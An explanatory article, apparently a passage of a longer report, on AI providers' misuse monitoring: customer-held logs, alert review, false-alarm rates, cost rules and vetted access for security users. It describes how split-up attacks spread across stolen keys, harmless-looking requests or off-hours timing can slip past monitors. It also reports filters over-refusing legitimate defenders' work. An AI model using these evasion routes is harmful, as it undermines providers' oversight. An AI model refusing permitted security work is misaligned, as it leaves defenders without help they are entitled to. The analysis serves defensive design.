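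Data stored with an AI company can also be stolen or demanded by a court. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never had their data. DeepLearning.AI points out that neither company has addressed whether a similar order could apply to logs on a customer's servers.

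Even if the data is moved, the provider's software still has to decrypt a conversation to analyse it, so the customer has to trust that the software does only what the provider promises. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali suggests reducing the need for trust with confidential computing, which runs software in a protected part of a machine that the machine's operator can't inspect, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check which software is running there. He lists software updates among the remaining difficulties. Providers may want to update their monitors within days of discovering a new attack, and customers who want to verify each version may slow that down.

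### Evidence that no single monitor can combine

Customer-held storage may also split the evidence about one attacker across several companies' data. Suppose an attacker steals keys from ten companies and sends 20 harmful requests through each, and each request adds 0.5 nats of evidence. A monitor that analyses each company's data separately will probably raise no alarm, because each total reaches only about 10 nats. A monitor that could recognise the attacker across all ten companies would normally raise the alarm after 28 of the 200 requests.

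Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can combine evidence from different customers. It could perhaps do this without moving any text, for example by comparing alerts or looking for the same malicious file in each company's traffic. But some information would still have to leave each customer's environment.

OpenAI's method of choosing what to store may cause a different gap. If a split-up attack consists of requests that look harmless, the classifier may refer few of them, and the rest would be stored only if the random sample included them. With a sample of one request in ten, an attacker would send about 280 requests before 28 appeared in storage. OpenAI can reduce this problem by setting the classifier to refer even slightly suspicious exchanges. Wrongly referring an exchange adds a stored record, which is much less of a nuisance than a refused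 answer.

### What the customer's review adds

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that regulated companies now have to staff the alert queue themselves. How much this delays detection depends almost entirely on the companies' working hours.

Suppose a thief's agent sends six requests a minute through a stolen key, and the monitor sends an alert after 28 requests, or just under five minutes. The customer's security team reads alerts from nine to five on weekdays. If alerts are equally likely at any hour of the week, about three quarters arrive when nobody is there. The average wait across all alerts is about 15 hours, in which the agent can send another 5,500 requests. An alert that arrives just after the team goes home on Friday goes unread for 64 hours.

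A large bank probably has people on duty all night. If they respond in half an hour, the agent sends 180 more requests in that time. That is far fewer, but still more than six times the number needed to detect the attack.

The customer's team may still reach the right decision faster than the AI provider's would. It can check whether the company scheduled a security test that day, cancel the key, and disconnect the affected computers. The provider would have to call the customer to ask about the test and would usually need the customer's help with the other two steps.

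Automation can shorten the wait. The alerts in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are Safety Cases, which contain neither prompts nor answers. Pogorelec reports that customers can retrieve them through an API and feed them into the software their security teams already use to collect alerts. A customer could therefore write a rule that suspends a key as soon as a serious case arrives, and staff could investigate in the morning. The stolen key in the example might then stop working within minutes, even on a Saturday night.

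This arrangement works well when the customer is the victim. If the attacker is the customer, or the only administrator who receives the alerts, the warning goes to the attacker. Anthropic limits the program to eligible organisations, which should exclude most front companies, but a dishonest employee who receives the alerts could still ignore or delete them. Sending severe cases to a second person, either elsewhere in the company or at the provider, would reduce that risk but also weaken confidentiality somewhat.

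### How much more misuse do these systems catch?

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue convincingly that some attacks are visible only across requests, but neither company reported in its announcement how many more attacks its new system catches. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two designs, neither company had published an independent audit. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper for details of Private Retention. A description of the design can help customers judge who has access to their data, but measuring the security benefit requires testing the system.

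The closest public evidence comes from the Oxford benchmark, in which a monitor that judged all of a user's tasks together flagged more decomposition attacks than one that read each message alone. But each attack took place within a single simulated transcript, so the monitors never had to work out which accounts belonged to the same attacker.

The companies could run a better test with the campaigns they have already investigated. For example, they could replay the requests from the operation that targeted 50 organisations through two monitors, one that reads each request alone and one that combines them, with both set to the same false positive rate. The most useful result would be how many requests each monitor let through before its first alarm.

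Anthropic could also compare the summer of 2026, when its 30-day rule applied on every platform that offered Fable 5, with the autumn, when some customers had zero data retention and nothing replaced the stored data. If stolen keys took much longer to detect in the autumn, that would support its case for storing data. The comparison would be imperfect, because many customers who benefited from the change had refused to use Fable 5 in the summer, and attackers were unusually active in October.

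## False alarms and the legitimate users they stop

Most people a misuse monitor flags have done nothing wrong, even if the monitor is very accurate. Misuse is so rare that a tiny error rate on harmless requests produces far more alerts than attackers do. The provider then has to spend time sorting the alerts or accept that most of the people it stops are innocent.

### Why almost every alert is wrong

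Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. At five minutes per alert, human review takes about 840 hours a day, or about 105 people working eight-hour shifts.

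Better recall would barely help, because even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful requests, 99% of its alerts would still be false. For half the alerts to be correct at 90% recall, the monitor could flag only about one harmless request in 110,000.

It is usually easier to add a second check that runs only on flagged requests. Suppose this check keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

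| Per day | First monitor alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 | about 86 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.9% | 46% |
| Human review | about 840 hours | about 15 hours |

The second check lowers overall recall from 90% to 85.5%, so the provider misses four or five more harmful requests a day. An extra 20 seconds for the check hardly matters before a five-minute human review, but a user waiting for a blocked answer will notice the delay.

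A provider with few reviewers may catch more misuse by adding the second check, even though the check lowers recall. A team with 100 hours a day can read 1,200 alerts. If it picks them at random from the first monitor's 10,000, it finds about 11 harmful requests. If the second check filters the alerts first, the team can read all that remain and find about 86.

The backlog also slows the response. If the team reviews the first monitor's alerts in order, at five minutes each, it ends the first day with about 740 hours of alerts left to review. A new alert then waits more than a week.

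This assumes that the second check can filter out the first monitor's mistakes. If the two tend to make the same mistakes and the second check keeps 10% of the false alerts, only 8% of the remaining alerts are correct and review takes about 90 hours.

False alarms also affect some users much more often than others. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of all harmless requests, and security professionals send 1% of the harmless requests but receive half of the false alarms. The monitor then flags 5% of their harmless requests, compared with about 0.05% of everyone else's. A security analyst might have requests flagged several times a day, while most users would rarely notice the monitor.

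### What a mistake costs

False alarms from real-time filters usually disrupt legitimate users the least. When Fable's filters block a request, Anthropic's apps send it to an Opus model instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic calling this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no such switch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, developers who use the model through the API have to set up the switch themselves.

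The more steps an agent's job takes, the more likely a false alarm is to stop it. Suppose a job takes 200 steps, any flag stops it, and the flags are independent. At the invented rates above, an ordinary user's job has about a 10% chance of stopping early, while a security professional's job is almost certain to stop.

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, describes a measurement of this cost. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Fable scored 5.1 points lower because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests worked on the fallback model. Sending a harmless request to a weaker model may therefore make the user easier to attack.

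A mistaken suspension does much more harm, since it can last a week and, at OpenAI, can affect a whole organisation. The provider can restore access, but a company whose product stopped working may already have lost customers.

Batch review doesn't interrupt anyone, but its false alarms can expose harmless private conversations to human reviewers. In the invented example, reviewers would read about 10,000 such conversations a day without the second check and about 100 with it. The users may never find out, and the provider can't undo the loss of privacy.

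### When stopping someone is worth it

Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being right. Acting on it prevents a loss *L* if the user is an attacker and costs *C* if the user is legitimate. On average, acting is worthwhile if

*p × L > (1 − p) × C*

When the probability of harm, *p*, is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the rule is approximately to act if *p* times the loss prevented exceeds the loss from stopping a legitimate user.

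The table applies the full rule to both versions of the monitor, with invented costs.

| Response | Cost of a mistake | Loss it must prevent if 0.9% of alerts are right | Loss it must prevent if 46% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the request to a weaker model | $1 | $111 | $1.17 |
| Have a person read the conversation | $10 | about $1,100 | $12 |
| Stop an agent's job | $50 | about $5,600 | $58 |
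| Suspend one person for a week | $2,000 | about $222,000 | about $2,300 |
| Suspend an organisation for a week | $100,000 | about $11 million | about $117,000 |

A provider can therefore use the first monitor's alerts to switch models, but it needs much better evidence before suspending anyone.

Only the loss that the provider can still prevent counts. Waiting for a careful review makes the provider more certain that the alert is right, but may leave less loss to prevent.

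Suppose an attacker would cause a $100,000 loss, $80,000 of it during an hour-long wait for review. The review costs $10 and is always correct. A pause costs a legitimate user $50, and the other costs are those in the table. If 0.9% of alerts are correct, the average results are as follows.

| Response | Average benefit per alert |
|---|---|
| Suspend immediately for a week | −$1,090 |
| Review first, then suspend attackers | $170 |
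| Pause immediately, then review | $830 |

The pause does best because it acts as early as the suspension but costs a legitimate user much less. It would lose this advantage if an hour's interruption cost a legitimate user about $720 or more, as it might for a company whose product depends on the model.

The rule is least useful when the possible loss is enormous and the probability is a guess. If a provider puts the loss from a biological attack at $10 billion and the cost of a blocked answer at $1, it should block any request with more than a 1 in 10 billion chance of leading to an attack. That could block much of the material in an ordinary biology course. The provider also has to estimate how much one answer would help an attacker, since a fact from a textbook adds almost nothing new.

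### Defenders refused during an attack

Security work produces many false alarms because defenders handle the same material as attackers. An analyst may need to take malware apart to find out what it did, or run an exploit to see whether a system is vulnerable.

Bianco (2026), who works at Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage. When a model refuses to explain an exploit or decode malware, the analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly while the attacker is still inside the network.

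Bianco's main example is the response to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The cloud model the company normally used refused its forensic request, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The switch delayed the response, though Bianco doesn't say by how long. He thinks most organisations would have struggled more, because Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models and it could switch at short notice.

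One case can't show how often defenders are refused. Bianco advises organisations to track their own refusal rates, which would give much better evidence.

Anthropic accepts many false alarms so that fewer harmful requests get through. Its filters for Fable 5 deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

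Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cyber filters are meant to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
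| Benign | Incident response, taking malware apart, fixing known flaws | Allow |

By this list, refusing to help an analyst investigate a break-in is a false positive, but refusing a hired penetration tester is not, because Anthropic designed the filter to block those requests. The tester is still a legitimate user who can't get the work done, so a company's count of false positives can be well below the number of legitimate users it stops.

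### What a 55% drop in blocks means

Anthropic has since reduced the number of interruptions. According to its safety documentation for Fable 5.1, the filters made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, although Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. In early testing on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories made up all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable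 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

The 55% drop covers all blocks, including correct ones and those that intentionally stopped penetration testers. We also can't work out how many blocks remain without knowing how many there were before. If Fable 5.1 had blocked 1,000 requests in a given amount of traffic, for example, Fable 5.2 would block about 450.

The 55% drop also doesn't show whether the new filter catches as many attacks. In the invented example, true alerts make up less than 1% of the total, so if the monitor stopped catching attacks altogether, the number of alerts would fall by less than 1%. That could easily go unnoticed beside a 55% drop. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but only tests with real or simulated attacks can support that.

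The remaining safeguards seem to lower Fable 5.2's performance on scientific work only slightly. It scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point gap is much smaller than the 5.1 points that Fable 5.1 lost on Terminal-Bench, but the tests differ, so comparing the gaps doesn't show how much the filters improved.

### Checking the user in advance

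A provider can avoid many false alarms by finding out who its users are before they ask anything. Suppose that one in 100 people who ask for a working exploit is an attacker, and that refusing a legitimate user costs $50. By the cost rule, refusing is worthwhile if it prevents at least about $5,000 in losses per attacker. Among vetted users, perhaps only one in 10,000 is an attacker, so refusing would have to prevent about $500,000 in losses per attacker.

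Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programs for security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 2026, and OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two.

| Access level | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | Target of two days |
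| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing power grids and systems for transfers between banks | No target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | No published target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | No published target |

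An individual who applies to Anthropic may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, keeps these images, but Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says its staff can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Organisations need a business registration number. Those that want Red Team access must also prove their experience, for instance with professional certifications or past test reports.

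Everyone in Anthropic's program must let the company keep their data, unless their organisation already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. A security team without an exemption therefore gives up some privacy to get fewer refusals.

OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue access to verify their identity and use a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Approval isn't automatic and covers only internal work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Daybreak Blue doesn't reduce refusals on some of OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so defenders who want fewer refusals have to use another model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

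OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that these checks won't prevent all misuse. OpenAI's contract terms also make most customers liable, without the usual limit, for third-party claims if someone misuses their access, which gives them a strong reason to watch their own staff.

Anthropic requires organisations in its program to replace their API keys at least every seven days, to limit the damage from stolen credentials. Under this rule, the key that the ShinyHunters affiliates used for about three weeks would have stopped working within a week. From 15 December 2026, even Defense access no longer allows long-lived keys.

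Applying after an attack has begun helps a defender little, because an ordinary application takes two days and many intrusions are over sooner. Work on behalf of clients requires separate approval from Anthropic, which takes about a week, so a security firm should get it before a victim calls. Rejected applicants must wait seven days to try again.

Both companies warn that false alarms may still block vetted users from doing permitted work. On several products, an administrator must also turn on the new access, so a team should test it before an emergency.

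### Do the filters only slow down defenders?

Criminals can use an unguarded model today, while a defender may wait days for permission to use a guarded one. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) makes this complaint angrily. The author, a software engineer, asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that he could fix by changing one line, but the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to the wait, the ID check and the loss of data privacy, and switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked that the fix worked.

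Anthropic lists fixing a known flaw as benign, so this block was probably a mistake. It also prevented almost no harm, because a freely available model could do the same work.

Bianco argues more broadly that attackers can choose models with few restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He says state-sponsored groups have already moved to models on their own computers after being banned by AI companies. He also thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that once made other models' restrictions worth tolerating.

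Some attackers switch models, but the October campaign appeared to use Claude Code as well as DeepSeek, and the cases in Anthropic's September report all involved Claude. These attackers evidently thought a guarded model was worth the trouble, perhaps because it was better or easier to use.

In the cost rule, the loss prevented is the difference between what an attacker could do with the guarded model and with the best alternative. This difference is close to zero for a simple flaw that any model can find, but may be very large for an advanced exploit. Anthropic makes a similar distinction by trying to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. With Fable 5.1, it went further and let everyone search source code for flaws.

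Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face and techtipsy did. As these models improve, filters become less effective against attackers, but refusals also do less harm to defenders who have an open-weight model ready. Defenders without one lose time finding a replacement, which is most harmful during an attack.

If Anthropic couldn't have used cautious filters, it might not have released Fable to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, points out that nobody had to use Fable and that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. A user whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 loses little except time compared with having only that model. This defence of the filters is weaker for someone who has built their work around Fable and finds out in an emergency which tasks it won't do.

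The complaint about false alarms is most convincing for routine security work, where blocking protects almost nobody and a delay can be harmful. It is much weaker for advanced exploits. A security team can reduce the risk of being blocked during an incident by testing the model beforehand on a sample of tasks from past incidents. If the model refuses some of them, the team then has time to apply for vetted access or set up an open-weight model.
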